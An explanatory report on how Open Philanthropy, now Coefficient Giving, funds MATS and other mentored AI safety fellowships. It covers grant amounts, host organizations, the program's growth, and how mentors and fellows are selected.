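# Open Philanthropy's funding of MATS and other mentored AI safety research fellowships

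## What a mentored AI safety fellowship is, and who pays for it

A mentored AI safety fellowship is a short, paid research program in which a newcomer (the fellow) works on a project under an established researcher (the mentor). AI safety is the study of how to keep advanced AI systems from doing serious harm, whether through accidents, misuse or a loss of human control. These fellowships began in AI alignment, a part of AI safety that the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) describes as building AI that follows human intent, avoids harmful side effects and stays under human oversight. The grantmaker Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, pays for much of this route into the field.

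MATS (now short for Machine Alignment, Transparency and Security) is the best-known program, and most of its fellows work in Berkeley, California, or in London. For the cohort that starts in January 2027, MATS offers twelve weeks with a stipend of $6,400 a month, plus housing, meals and travel. Fellows on technical tracks can also spend up to $16,000 a month on computing, because experiments on AI models need a lot of it. The terms for autumn 2026 were ten weeks and $5,000 a month. Each fellow joins a stream led by one mentor, or a few who work together, with a research agenda. MATS says fellows also get office space, seminars and a research manager who helps them define and carry out their project, and that they present their results at a closing symposium. Some then win an extension, a further period of funded research.

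Fellows leave with a piece of research, a mentor who can vouch for it, and many new acquaintances, but no degree. According to the *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective*, the median fellow in that cohort made five professional connections and found five possible collaborators. Mentorship was the most valuable element for 38% of the cohort.

### Why supervision was scarce

The case for such programs starts from a shortage of mentors. Ryan Kidd, who co-leads MATS, argues that producing a researcher takes a long time, that many drop out, and that the training often requires apprenticeship because experienced researchers cannot write down everything they know. In the winter of 2023-24, MATS estimated that the field had about 500 technical researchers, only some of whom were senior enough to supervise anyone. Its own cohort that winter was about 60 people, equal to about an eighth of the field.

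When the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative (SERI) advertised the second MATS cohort in 2022, its organizers called alignment research "pre-paradigmatic", meaning that the field had no agreed set of questions and methods for newcomers to learn. They thought working one-to-one with a mentor was the quickest way into the field, and that a curriculum alone would work less well for many people. They also said that mentor time limited the program.

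Of the roughly 20 mentors MATS surveyed in winter 2023-24, 95% said that time spent on one more fellow would have come out of their own projects, and 74% said that mentoring displaced the same work they did outside MATS. All of them had already agreed to mentor, so the survey missed researchers who declined because mentoring would take too much time from their work. Mentoring would probably displace more of a typical senior researcher's work.

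Besides supervising, a researcher who wants to take on a newcomer without a program has to advertise, read the applications, and find money for a salary, a desk and somewhere for the newcomer to live in one of the most expensive regions of the United States. In an appeal for donations on Manifund, a public fundraising site for charitable projects, MATS says that it takes over the advertising and logistics and helps select applicants. Mentors still write their own selection questions and choose their own fellows. It is hard to say how much time this saves them. The only available figure is for research managers, who handle some of the coaching a mentor would otherwise do. The median mentor in winter 2023-24 gained four productive hours from them and got 10% more done. Four hours is very little over a program of about two months. If MATS saves mentors a great deal of time, most of the saving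 must come from recruitment, housing and payroll.

The organizers believed that many potential alignment researchers were held back by "more mundane barriers" than a lack of talent. These people knew nobody in the field who could mentor them, had no peers to discuss research with, could not afford months without income, or did not want to take the risk. An organization with a budget can remove most of these barriers, but the 2022 program itself added to the risk. Applicants did four weeks of part-time reading and a two-week trial project, and only those who did well moved on to the eight weeks in Berkeley. A reader replied under the announcement that a student who gave up another summer job for the program could lose both, and that cautious candidates would not apply. By winter 2023-24, only one mentor, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, still used such a trial to decide whom to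 accept.

### The theory of change

A theory of change is a charity's account of how its activities lead to the result it wants. MATS first published one in the 2022 announcement. In the Manifund appeal, it summarized the theory as finding fellows and speeding up their development, supporting mentors, and helping the field pursue more research agendas at once.

Kidd says that MATS puts speeding up people who already want to work on AI safety ahead of persuading others to join the field. Its ideal applicant in 2022 already knew the material of an introductory alignment course, had done some kind of technical research, and strongly wanted a career in the field. MATS tries to give fellows depth in one specialty, breadth across the others, and what it calls taste, meaning good judgment about which questions are worth asking and when to drop a line of work. The benefit of a place therefore depends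 on how much sooner, or how much better, a fellow does work that he or she might have attempted anyway.

The fellowships are meant to offer mentors practical benefits. Fellows work as research assistants, criticize the mentor's proposals, and may become hires. The 2022 organizers preferred that fellows spend their first few months on the mentor's agenda rather than their own. Mentors also get practice at supervising, and the organizers hoped that some fellows would later mentor others, so that the shortage of supervisors would ease with each cohort. In winter 2023-24, the benefits mentors named most often were helping new researchers, gaining experience as a mentor, advancing AI safety in general, and advancing their own projects.

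MATS's third aim is to "parallelize" research. Nobody knows which approach to alignment will work, so MATS wants to back many approaches that are unlikely to fail for the same reason. How much a mentor adds therefore depends on who the other mentors are, since a tenth mentor with the same agenda adds less than the first. MATS has not always achieved the variety of approaches it wanted. At the end of the winter 2023-24 program, 52% of fellows' presentations were on interpretability, the study of what goes on inside neural networks. MATS said afterwards that it would shift its portfolio away from such a heavy concentration.

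Whether it is wise to grow a field this way depends a good deal on how soon very capable AI arrives. Replying to worries about "mass movement building", MATS granted that rapid growth is a risk and that, given plenty of time, it would be prudent to do slower, more careful research in sequence. Its managers expected little time, so they set out to expand the field as fast as the supply of mentors and good applicants allowed. The most concrete worry is that the programs train more researchers than anyone will pay. MATS answers that some alumni have founded organizations that hire others, that it expects more employers and funders to appear, and that fellows who return to a university or company can still do useful work there. The forecast about funders has held up fairly well, as the 2026 figures below indicate.

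MATS also concedes that apprenticeship can lead fellows to adopt their mentors' assumptions without testing them, which would undermine the program's aim of diversifying research. It therefore requires each fellow, one month into the in-person phase, to write a research plan that explains what danger the project addresses and how the work would reduce it. It also mixes fellows from different streams in housing and discussion groups. Several fellows have changed mentors partway through when their interests diverged.

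### Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving

Open Philanthropy began as a partnership between GiveWell, which looks for charities that do the most good per dollar, and Good Ventures, the foundation of Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz. Moskovitz co-founded Facebook and later the software company Asana. Open Philanthropy became independent in June 2017 (GiveWell, 2017) and renamed itself Coefficient Giving on November 18, 2025. It explained the new name as part of a plan to work with many more donors, and turned its program areas into funds that outsiders can pay into (Coefficient Giving, 2025).

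Most of the money still comes from Tuna and Moskovitz, a couple who have committed to giving away the vast majority of their wealth in their lifetimes. They had given over $4 billion with the organization's help by the time it was renamed. Other donors contributed over $100 million in 2024 and more than twice that in 2025, when Coefficient Giving directed over $1 billion in total.

In its grant notices, Open Philanthropy writes that it "recommended a grant" rather than that it gave money, as it did for the three grants that paid for the third MATS cohort. The reason is legal. The staff who investigate and recommend grants work for a company, Open Philanthropy LLC, but the money comes from other entities. Open Philanthropy's *Governance* lists the usual sources as the Good Ventures Foundation, donor-advised funds (accounts from which a donor directs gifts to charities), and two affiliates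 with a different tax status. Coefficient Giving's *Our Structure* shows that this arrangement stayed almost the same after the renaming.

For a grantee like MATS, Open Philanthropy's recommendation to Good Ventures is in practice the decision. Good Ventures had no employees when Open Philanthropy described the arrangement, so it had no experts of its own to weigh the advice. In 2023 it funded $575 million in grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation, and about $4 million in other areas that interested the foundation. Tuna chairs the board that governs the company whose staff make the recommendations, and Moskovitz sits on it.

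Responsibility for the fellowships moved within Open Philanthropy early on. The organization listed its grants for the third MATS cohort under potential risks from advanced AI, alongside research, but listed those for the fourth under growth of the community of people who work on global catastrophic risks. The team behind that second heading is now called capacity building. Its call for proposals, Coefficient Giving's *Funding for work that builds capacity to address risks from transformative AI*, defines such work as helping new people into the field, supporting those already there, and contributing to public discussion of advanced AI. It gives MATS as an example of a training and mentorship program. The call is not primarily for research, so a fellowship has to justify its grant mainly by the people it trains, with good papers as a bonus.

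Asya Bergal, a member of that team, gives the fullest statement of the funder's reasoning in *The case for AI safety capacity-building work* (2026). The team had 11 staff, a third of Coefficient Giving's AI grantmakers, and gave away over $150 million in 2025, with MATS among its biggest grantees. Bergal starts from what she calls the multiplier effect, that a person who brings one equally talented friend into the field for life roughly doubles their own contribution, and may need only a little time to do it. The argument assumes that such persuasion works and that the friend is as good, and Bergal spends most of the essay on evidence for the first assumption. The argument also fits MATS imperfectly, because the multiplier effect depends on bringing in people who would not otherwise have entered the field, whereas MATS says it mostly accelerates people who were already on their way.

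Bergal, who has an obvious stake in how the work is judged, considers it strongly positive overall but accepts that it can do harm, for example by misrepresenting ideas to a wide audience or by giving influence to people who make the field worse. Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that does its own AI safety research, offers a more detached comparison in the same essay. He sees Redwood and MATS as two philosophies of how to get more research done and finds it very unclear which is better, though he calls MATS "at the very least competitive". Coefficient Giving funds both organizations. It awarded Redwood about $36.6 million in November 2025, according to TNW's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI's rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*.

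### Why one funder matters so much

Until recently, AI safety had few large donors besides Coefficient Giving. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest from mid-2026, puts Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants in 2025 at about $400 million and those of the next largest funder, Longview Philanthropy, at about $60 million. Everyone else on the list gave $35 million or less. Many of these numbers are best guesses from public information, and the Coefficient Giving figure excludes its unpublished grants. They roughly support the complaint in *Two Coefficient Givings beat one twice as big* that the organization outspends almost every other AI safety funder by a factor of ten or more. That ratio seems to be shrinking. The bulletin's projections for 2026 are $1 billion from Coefficient Giving, $350 million from Longview and $250 million from the OpenAI Foundation, which made no AI safety grants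 in 2025.

MATS has long looked for other donors, among them the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn finances. Kidd explained in an update to the Manifund appeal that diverse funding sources allow larger programs and more varied research. MATS chooses its mentors before its fellows, and it has said that the number of fellows it can take depends partly on how enthusiastic funders are about that season's mentors. A dominant funder can therefore shift the mix of research agendas without vetoing anyone, by paying for more places when it likes the list of mentors.

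MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety* describes a stream in which four of the grantmaker's employees also serve as mentors. They work on its technical research team, not the capacity-building team that pays for fellowships. Fellows work as junior grantmakers, investigating proposals, interviewing experts and helping shape future calls for funding. One background the mentors look for is previous participation in an AI safety mentorship program.

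## How MATS grew and which grants paid for each stage

MATS began in autumn 2021 as a six-week trial at the Stanford Existential Risks Initiative, with alignment theorist Evan Hubinger as the only mentor. The organizers wrote in *ML Alignment Theory Program under Evan Hubinger*, posted as the trial ended, that they aimed to get more people working on alignment theory, the conceptual and mathematical side of the field. They offered newcomers mentorship, funding and a community.

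The trial's last task was a distillation, a clearer account of someone else's research. Each participant chose a piece to explain and extend from a set Hubinger had picked. Most of these pieces were posts on the Alignment Forum, a website for technical discussion of alignment. The organizers expected to publish 10 to 15 distillations between December 7 and 17, so the trial probably had about that many participants. Hubinger then used each distillation to decide whether its writer could go on to do new research with a mentor. This suited a program with one mentor, because he knew the originals and could tell fairly quickly whether someone had understood them. The next stage needed more supervision than one person could give, so the organizers used the same announcement to invite researchers Hubinger knew to take on a participant whose post they liked.

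In November 2021, Open Philanthropy recommended three grants totaling $195,000 for MATS, which it described as a two-month program in which students research alignment problems under a mentor. That description fits the stage after the trial better than the trial itself. The trial had started around the end of October, so Open Philanthropy committed the money before anyone outside the program had seen what the participants could do. The grants were small enough that it could afford to be wrong, and it already knew some of the people, since it described the award as a follow-up to support it had given in May 2021.

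### Why the money went through other organizations

The $195,000 went to the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI), a US public charity. MATS was not yet a legal entity, so it could not sign a lease, employ anyone or accept a charitable grant. An existing organization, called a host organization, had to hold the money and spend it on the program's behalf.

Stanford could have hosted MATS. Open Philanthropy's *Stanford Existential Risks Initiative* lists two grants to the initiative, $630,000 for general support and $1.5 million for education about global catastrophic risks, neither specifically for MATS. But universities often take a long time to approve hires and contracts and usually keep part of a grant for overhead, which is awkward for a program that has to pay stipends and rent rooms within a month or two of getting its money.

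BERI specialized in this problem. Andrew Critch founded it in 2017, and according to the EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*, it gives free services and support to university groups that try to reduce existential risk. By July 2022 it had received more than $7 million from Jaan Tallinn and more than $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy, so it already had the staff and track record to handle grants of this size. Open Philanthropy did not publish its reasons for choosing BERI, but convenience seems enough to explain the choice.

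### Berkeley, then London

In April 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended three more grants to BERI for the second cohort, totaling $1,008,127, five times the first award. It now described the program as "an educational seminar and independent research program" with talks and workshops, meant to connect participants with the alignment researchers in Berkeley. The eight-week main phase took place in Berkeley. From the second cohort onward, fellows worked there, while Stanford supplied the organizers and the name.

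Open Philanthropy changed the published amount in January 2023, months after the summer 2022 program. The $1,008,127 may therefore be more or less than MATS expected when it decided how many people to admit.

MATS opened a branch in London for fellows who wanted to continue their research after Berkeley. In October 2022, Open Philanthropy awarded $457,380 to Conjecture, an AI alignment company, to provide these fellows with office space and operations support (*Conjecture — SERI MATS Program in London*). The award was 45% of what Open Philanthropy had given the main program in April, so extensions were already a large part of the funding when MATS was only on its second cohort.

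In April 2023, Open Philanthropy awarded Conjecture $245,000 for a London extension of the third MATS cohort (*Conjecture — SERI MATS (2023)*). This was its last published award to Conjecture for MATS.

### Two hosts, and the end of the Stanford connection

The third cohort ran in the winter of 2022-23 and brought the largest funding increase of the early years. In November 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended $2,047,268 to BERI for it, and another $1,538,000 to AI Safety Support, a nonprofit that helps people who want to work on AI safety. Not counting the London extension, the two awards total about $3.6 million, three and a half times the April figure for the second cohort.

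For the next year and a half, two hosts shared the funding for every cohort. In June 2023, Open Philanthropy granted BERI $428,942 and AI Safety Support $1,240,840 for the fourth cohort. In November 2023, it granted BERI $2,641,368 and AI Safety Support $732,631 for the fifth. AI Safety Support's share went from 43% to 74% to 22% over the three cohorts. These swings suggest that the hosts divided the work anew for each cohort, rather than each always covering the same costs, such as salaries or rent.

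Total awards also fell to about $1.7 million for the fourth cohort, less than half of the third's, before rising to about $3.4 million for the fifth. Open Philanthropy gave no reason for the drop. MATS may have had money left over from the third cohort, or raised more from other donors that summer. In either case, the amount awarded for a cohort is a poor guide to what that cohort cost.

Counts of fellows for these years are rougher than the grant figures. Longterm Wiki, which compiles its numbers from other sources, lists 213 fellows and 47 mentors across the first five programs. The fifth had about 60 fellows and 20 mentors, which leaves about 150 fellows for the first four. If the first cohort was as small as the trial suggests, the next three averaged roughly 40 to 50 fellows.

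Stanford dropped out of MATS during 2023. In June Open Philanthropy still described both of its grants as support for a collaboration with the Stanford initiative. In November it described BERI and AI Safety Support as collaborating with each other. Good Ventures' *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — MATS (November 2023)* confirms the November date. Stanford's departure probably changed little, since the program already took place in Berkeley and its money had never passed through the university.

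Open Philanthropy also began calling the program "ML Alignment & Theory Scholars" instead of "ML Alignment Theory Scholars". It had earlier listed only AI alignment as the program's subject, but now listed alignment, interpretability and governance, which covers law and policy. The organizers had set up the 2021 trial to produce alignment theorists. Two years later, more than half of the fellows' presentations were on interpretability, so the old name no longer fitted.

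### A charity of its own

MATS Research, the nonprofit that now runs the program, began handling its own money in 2024. Until then, according to MATS's *Financial Transparency*, BERI was its fiscal sponsor, meaning that BERI received gifts on its behalf and was legally responsible for how they were spent. MATS Research already legally existed in 2023, and for that year it filed the very short return that the IRS accepts from charities with almost no income.

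Its first recorded gift was $1,000 from BERI on January 29, 2024, presumably to test the bank details, and $499,000 followed four days later. BERI sent another $500,000 in May and again in June. BERI's 2024 tax return, as reproduced by Siviq, shows a slightly higher total of $1,521,400, about a fifth of BERI's spending that year. A last $450,000 came in March 2025.

BERI made these transfers from money it already held for MATS. Some of that money had very likely come from Open Philanthropy's November 2023 grants, so adding the transfers to the grants would count those dollars twice. The transfers also suggest that MATS was still spending money from the BERI years well into 2025.

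Open Philanthropy made its first award directly to the new charity in June 2024. *MATS Research — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0* covers two grants totaling $3,382,029 for the sixth and seventh cohorts, in summer 2024 and winter 2024-25. A month earlier, Open Philanthropy had recommended two grants totaling $2,381,609 to AI Safety Support, listed as *AI Safety Support — MATS Program 6.0 + 7.0*. The two titles differ only in the recipient, so the June award may have replaced the earlier one.

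MATS and AI Safety Support each received their own money for the same two cohorts, so both awards belong in the total. MATS received $3,000,000 on June 11, 2024 and $382,029 on November 15. These payments add up exactly to the June award and are evidently its two grants. MATS lists no payments from AI Safety Support.

Covering two cohorts with one award was a first step away from paying season by season, and it helps explain the new charity's accounts. Impala's *MATS RESEARCH INC*, an entry in a database of grant-seeking charities, lists revenue of $6.3 million and expenses of $2.9 million for 2024. MATS Research ended the year with $3.4 million in hand, at least partly because it had already been paid for a cohort that would do most of its work in 2025.

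The $2.9 million figure is too low for the whole program because MATS Research's accounts do not include AI Safety Support's spending. AI Safety Support continued to receive grants for MATS through 2024. It was awarded $3.1 million that year, 43% of Open Philanthropy's total awards for MATS.

### Paying for extensions and for research

Two smaller awards in late 2024 paid for research. Good Ventures' *AI Safety Support — MATS Program Extension*, awarded in October, provided $709,567 to let up to 10 mentors and fellows continue their work. Good Ventures' *MATS Research — AI Safety Research Expenses*, awarded in December, provided $660,000 for the research costs of projects in the winter 2024-25 cohort. MATS received that money on December 30.

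By this time the extension had grown from an optional extra into almost a second program. The *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective* describes a four-month phase after the ten-week program, which for the fifth cohort officially ran from April 1 to July 25, 2024. MATS supported these fellows through their mentors and its own staff. For later extensions, the retrospective recommends adding research managers, particularly for career coaching, help with writing papers, and project management. It also recommends better support for remote fellows and a somewhat firmer structure, with a formal start and end and milestones set by conference deadlines. A year later, in *Apply to MATS 8.0*, the call for the summer 2025 cohort, MATS offered extensions of six to twelve months.

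Grants for single cohorts are poorly suited to longer extensions. With two cohorts a year, a fellow who finishes the main program in August and stays for twelve more months is still being paid during the next winter and summer cohorts. MATS would then be supporting fellows from three cohorts at once, each cohort on a separate grant.

Open Philanthropy was inconsistent in moving its MATS grants from the heading of AI risk to that of capacity building. For the fourth cohort, it filed AI Safety Support's grants under capacity building and BERI's under AI risk. In 2024 it filed the two large program awards under capacity building and the October and December awards under AI risk. This split doesn't fully fit a division of labor in which one team paid for the program and the other for the research, because another award for research expenses, discussed below, is under capacity building.

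When Open Philanthropy was renamed Coefficient Giving, it gained another fund that might make such grants. Coefficient Giving's *Global Catastrophic Risks Opportunities* describes a fund for work outside the dedicated AI and biosecurity funds. The fund covers research fellowships and support for people changing careers, and it has made more than 250 grants worth over $400 million. Its team includes Eli Rose, the program director for capacity building.

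### Two years of general support

In May 2025 Open Philanthropy awarded MATS Research $23,648,000 over two years as general support, which a charity can spend on whatever its work requires. Nearly all the earlier awards were for a named cohort, extension or set of research costs.

This award is more than half of everything Open Philanthropy has publicly awarded for MATS. Spread over two years, it comes to $11.8 million a year. The awards for the sixth and seventh cohorts, including the extension and research expenses, total between $8.8 million and $9.5 million for a year's work, so the increase in annual funding is only about 25% to 35%.

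The number of fellows rose by a similar proportion. Longterm Wiki lists a later running total of 357 fellows and 75 mentors. If that total stops at the seventh cohort, the sixth and seventh averaged 72 fellows each. The same site lists 98 fellows and 57 mentors for the eighth cohort, in summer 2025, which is more mentors than the first five programs had together.

MATS grew by recruiting many more mentors, although a shortage of mentors was expected to limit its growth. It had about three fellows for each mentor in winter 2023-24 and 1.7 in summer 2025, so each mentor supervised fewer people on average. The ratio may exaggerate the change because some streams have several mentors who share fellows, but there is no sign that MATS expanded by giving each mentor more fellows.

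Season-by-season funding had left MATS with little time to plan. Open Philanthropy made its awards in April, May or June for the summer cohorts and in November for the winter ones, when the organizers must already have done much of their recruiting. In 2024 the first direct payment reached MATS on June 11. If that summer's cohort started around June 16, as the 2025 one did, the money arrived only days before it began. Funding on this schedule makes it hard to sign a lease for the following year or offer a research manager a permanent job.

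Even the two-year grant came late for the summer 2025 cohort. Applications closed on April 18, Open Philanthropy made the award in May, and the first large payment arrived on July 23, in the sixth week of a ten-week program. The payment was $11,823,980, which is $20 short of half the two-year total, possibly because of a bank transfer fee. MATS must have paid for the first weeks of that summer with other money, perhaps the $4.6 million that the Good Ventures Foundation had sent in early May. The longer grant helped afterwards, when MATS could plan the next few cohorts knowing roughly how much money it would have.

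General support also changes what the grantmaker judges. When it funds one cohort at a time, it can decide twice a year how many places to pay for, based on its view of that season's mentors. With a two-year grant, it assesses the organization once and leaves the choice of mentors to MATS. It keeps some influence because MATS will want the grant renewed, but it can't reduce this funding for a single season if that season's mentors disappoint it.

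The drawback is that MATS now depends heavily on one funding decision. The two-year grant period that began in May 2025 ends in May 2027, just after the winter 2027 cohort finishes on April 10. MATS will need a new award before the summer of 2027 unless some of the money lasts longer or other donors contribute.

Coefficient Giving's own growth partly explains the timing of the grant. Its *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that the funder's total giving rose by over 50% that year. Coefficient Giving directed more than $1 billion in 2025, so the whole two-year grant equals less than 2.4% of that year's giving.

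### Three cohorts a year

The grant paid for MATS at roughly its 2025 size, but the organization wanted to grow. In an appeal for its 2026 programs, Kidd described MATS as supporting 100 fellows twice a year and as "well-funded by Coefficient Giving". He sought more money to raise the summer and winter cohorts of 2026 to 120 fellows each, add an autumn fellowship, and start a residency lasting one to two years. Two cohorts of 120 would be more fellows in one year than MATS had supported in its first five programs combined.

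The summer 2026 program was also longer, at twelve weeks instead of the previous summer's ten. If MATS filled all 120 places, the fellows spent nearly 50% more time on research in total than the 98 fellows of summer 2025, although there were only about 20% more of them.

MATS went ahead with the autumn cohort, scheduling it for September 28 to December 4, 2026, in Berkeley and London. The next cohort starts on January 19, 2027. With three cohorts in a row, of twelve, ten and twelve weeks, MATS has fellows in its main program for 34 weeks of the year, up from 20 when it ran two ten-week programs. This makes better use of permanent staff and offices and gives mentors another season to choose from, but it leaves staff much less time between cohorts to select the next fellows.

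Two of the research tracks in the autumn were new. One is for people who want to found organizations or build up the field, and MATS now says that it trains "researchers and founders". MATS also offered biosecurity, the prevention of pandemics and biological attacks. These subjects are very different from the alignment theory of 2021. The funder, Coefficient Giving, has similar interests. MATS says that fellows in the stream run by the funder's staff might scope projects in which Coefficient Giving would help to start new organizations.

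MATS has also returned to London, where it is better established than in 2022. *MATS Summer 2026 Fellow* told applicants that most fellows would work in Berkeley and some might join UK-based mentors at the London office, which was also a fallback for anyone who could not get a US visa. MATS depended on Conjecture for its London desks in 2022, but it now has its own UK company, MATS Research UK Ltd, whose only member is the American charity.

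### What the grants add up to

The table lists the published awards for MATS. BERI, AI Safety Support and Conjecture hosted the program, and the charity MATS Research has run it since 2024.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2021 | BERI | $195,000 | First cohort |
| Apr 2022 | BERI | $1,008,127 | Second cohort |
| Oct 2022 | Conjecture | $457,380 | London extension of the second cohort |
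| Nov 2022 | BERI | $2,047,268 | Third cohort |
| Nov 2022 | AI Safety Support | $1,538,000 | Third cohort |
| Apr 2023 | Conjecture | $245,000 | London extension of the third cohort |
| Jun 2023 | BERI | $428,942 | Fourth cohort |
| Jun 2023 | AI Safety Support | $1,240,840 | Fourth cohort |
| Nov 2023 | BERI | $2,641,368 | MATS program, with AI Safety Support |
| Nov 2023 | AI Safety Support | $732,631 | Fifth cohort (winter 2023-24) |
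| May 2024 | AI Safety Support | $2,381,609 | Sixth and seventh cohorts |
| Jun 2024 | MATS Research | $3,382,029 | Sixth and seventh cohorts |
| Oct 2024 | AI Safety Support | $709,567 | Extension for up to 10 mentors and fellows |
| Dec 2024 | MATS Research | $660,000 | Research expenses, winter 2024-25 |
| 2025 | MATS Research | $2,321,550 | Research expenses, winter 2024-25 (may include the $660,000) |
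| May 2025 | MATS Research | $23,648,000 | Two years of general support |

The row for the pair of grants totaling $2,321,550 is uncertain. The pair could be a second round of money, or it could be the $660,000 plus one later grant of $1,661,550. Open Philanthropy gave the pair the same purpose as the December 2024 award and the same title with "(2025)" added. A second round seems more likely, since Open Philanthropy usually adds a year to tell a new award from an older one. MATS's list of receipts doesn't resolve this, because no payment or pair of payments on it matches either version.

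The answer makes little difference to the total. The sixteen awards add up to $43.6 million if the pair is all new money and $43.0 million if it includes the $660,000. Leaving the pair out gives $41.3 million, which is too low in either case. About $13.6 million of the total, a little under a third, went through the three hosts.

A larger uncertainty concerns the money MATS received in 2025. Coefficient Giving and Good Ventures paid it $20.0 million that year, including $11.8 million for the first half of the two-year grant. The remaining $8.2 million came in two Good Ventures payments in May and one of $3,629,280 in September, the only payment recorded after July. The research-expenses grants can explain at most $2.3 million of that remainder.

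That leaves at least $5.9 million with no published award. Coefficient Giving may have paid part of the second half of the two-year grant early, which would leave the total unchanged. But it paid an even half in July, and a funder that splits a grant in two usually pays the second half in one payment too. Alternatively, it may have made further grants to MATS without publishing them, as it has done with other grants. That would bring its support for MATS since 2021 to about $49.5 million.

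## How mentors are chosen and fellows matched to them

The grants pay for a limited number of places each season. MATS chooses mentors first, then admits fellows to work with them. In the early years, choosing mentors took little effort because MATS accepted almost everyone who offered. For summer 2023 it had 15 mentors and had rejected only about two others. Its leaders read the offers and decided among themselves.

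The *MATS Winter 2023-24 Retrospective* describes how the program's leaders chose mentors. They considered how much a mentor's research might reduce catastrophic risk, what trusted experts thought of it, whether it could open up a new line of work, how much experience the mentor had, and what the mentor would do without MATS. The last criterion could count against a very good researcher whose university already supplied plenty of students, because that researcher had less to gain from the program.

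MATS received 87 mentor applications for its winter 2024-25 cohort. The applicants together expected to take 223 fellows, but MATS had room for about 80.

### Rating the mentors

MATS staff are not experts in every branch of AI safety, so they rely on what they call a "chain of trust". MATS picks advisors, the advisors rate mentors, the mentors pick fellows, and the fellows often pick their own projects.

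MATS listed about 100 potential advisors, cut the list to about 30 and invited them. Twelve were available. They came from AI safety nonprofits, safety teams at AI companies, policy think tanks and grantmaking organizations. Half worked on interpretability and half on control, which means limiting the harm an AI system could do even if it were trying to cause harm. Only one worked on agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how agents reason and act. Because most of the people invited were unavailable, the balance of the panel depended a good deal on who had time.

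Advisors gave a score from 1 to 10 to each applicant whose work they knew. They could also say how confident they were, declare a conflict of interest, and suggest a minimum and an ideal number of fellows for each mentor. The median applicant got four reviews, and everyone got at least three except one who applied late and got one.

MATS generally accepted applicants whose ratings averaged 7 or more. It also took some who averaged between 5 and 7 to widen the range of research, partly because it suspected that its panel was biased. For neglected areas, it gave more attention to advisors who specialized in them. It set both cut-offs with its 80 places in mind, so an average of 7 might not be enough in another season. With only four reviews, one advisor giving a 4 instead of an 8 lowers an applicant's average by a full point, half the width of the 5-to-7 range.

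MATS then divided the places using the advisors' scores and suggested numbers, and for returning mentors it also used ratings from its research managers and former fellows. It later accepted one very prominent researcher who had come forward after it expected to be finished. Several mentors took fewer fellows than MATS offered them, so it gave the spare places to other mentors and to people on its waiting list. It ended with 77 fellows.

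| Track | Applied to mentor | Accepted | Places for fellows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 24 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 17 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 18 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| AI agency | 15 | 6 | 10 |

(The published counts cover 86 of the 87 applicants. Evaluations are tests for dangerous abilities or behavior, and the agency track includes agent foundations and work on how AI agents might cooperate.)

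MATS had promised to reduce the share of interpretability after it dominated the previous winter. The table shows that it did so by accepting 29% of interpretability mentor applicants, compared with 61% in oversight and control. The interpretability mentors it accepted got the most fellows each, about 2.6 compared with 1.3 for governance mentors, so interpretability still had 23% of the places.

### Who checks the advisors

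MATS at first kept its advisors' names secret so that they could be frank about colleagues. In a comment on the announcement, a reader objected that statistics about the panel did not let outsiders judge whether to trust it, and suggested that willing advisors go public. MATS compared its system to anonymous peer review at a journal, where everything depends on the editors, and wrote that the editors in its case were "the MATS team and our primary funders". By that comparison, Open Philanthropy, by far the largest funder, helps vouch for the choice of mentors as well as paying for it.

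MATS later published the names of ten of the twelve advisors, including Neel Nanda and Lee Sharkey, who had both mentored in the fifth cohort. MATS ignored any rating advisors gave themselves and asked them to declare other conflicts. People who have built a career on one approach tend to think well of others who use it, and these rules do not address that. MATS's only stated correction for it is to take some applicants from the 5-to-7 band.

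Demand to mentor kept growing. According to MATS's *Summer 2025*, 115 people applied to mentor in the eighth cohort, which ended up with 57 mentors. By September 2026, mentor selection had become a full-time job with a salary of up to $180,000. According to MATS's *(Senior) Program Manager, Mentor Selection* (2026), the manager will recruit mentors, collect opinions from advisors and a Mentor Selection Committee, and propose how many fellows each mentor and each research agenda should get. For returning mentors, the manager will also consider fellows' ratings and how the fellows' research and careers turned out. MATS's leaders make the final decisions.

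The job is advertised as similar to grantmaking, which is apt because the two-year grant leaves the choice of mentors to MATS. MATS now places about 300 fellows a year.

### When each stream chose its own fellows

For most of its history, MATS let the mentors of each stream choose their fellows. Applicants filled in a short general form and then applied to particular mentors, who wrote their own questions. In winter 2023-24, David Dalrymple asked applicants for their favorite formal definition of a stochastic hybrid system, a mathematical model that combines smooth change, sudden jumps and chance. Jessica Rumbelow asked what they could learn about a model's training data from its outputs alone. Nanda asked them to spend about ten hours on a small open problem and show how far they got.

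In its appeal for donations, MATS said it deferred to mentors on which applicants to accept, rather than selecting applicants itself and matching them to mentors afterwards. It thought mentors were the best judges of who could contribute to their projects. It also believed that a few exceptional fellows would account for most of the program's impact, so it wanted questions hard enough to distinguish excellent applicants from good ones. Since it saw mentors' time as the scarcest resource, it would rather turn away a strong applicant than admit a weak one.

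MATS accepted 15% of its 429 applicants in winter 2023-24, but individual mentors accepted from 2.6% to 33% of theirs. The previous summer, one mentor found nobody good enough and took no fellows. An applicant's chances therefore depended heavily on which streams they picked, and a popular mentor could easily have rejected a better applicant than a less popular mentor accepted.

Applying was also a lot of work. *My experience applying to MATS 6.0* records 31 hours spent on the summer 2024 application, which offered a choice of 40 mentors. The applicant answered written questions for 13 of them, and only three of those led to interviews. In all, twelve mentors interviewed the applicant, nine of them in a single week, and five made offers. One offer came from a mentor whose questions the applicant had skipped for lack of time. The applicant then turned MATS down for another opportunity. The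 post acknowledges that this case was unusual, but several mentors must have interviewed each popular applicant to fill a single place.

MATS first tried to save mentors time with a coding test from the company CodeSignal, with mixed results. In winter 2023-24 it could afford tests for only 20% to 32% of each mentor's applicants, so mentors still had to read applications to decide who should take the test. Of the fellows they accepted, 40% had perfect scores, compared with 15% of applicants. One mentor turned down an applicant with a perfect score and another who came close, then said in a later survey that they would have welcomed more programming experience.

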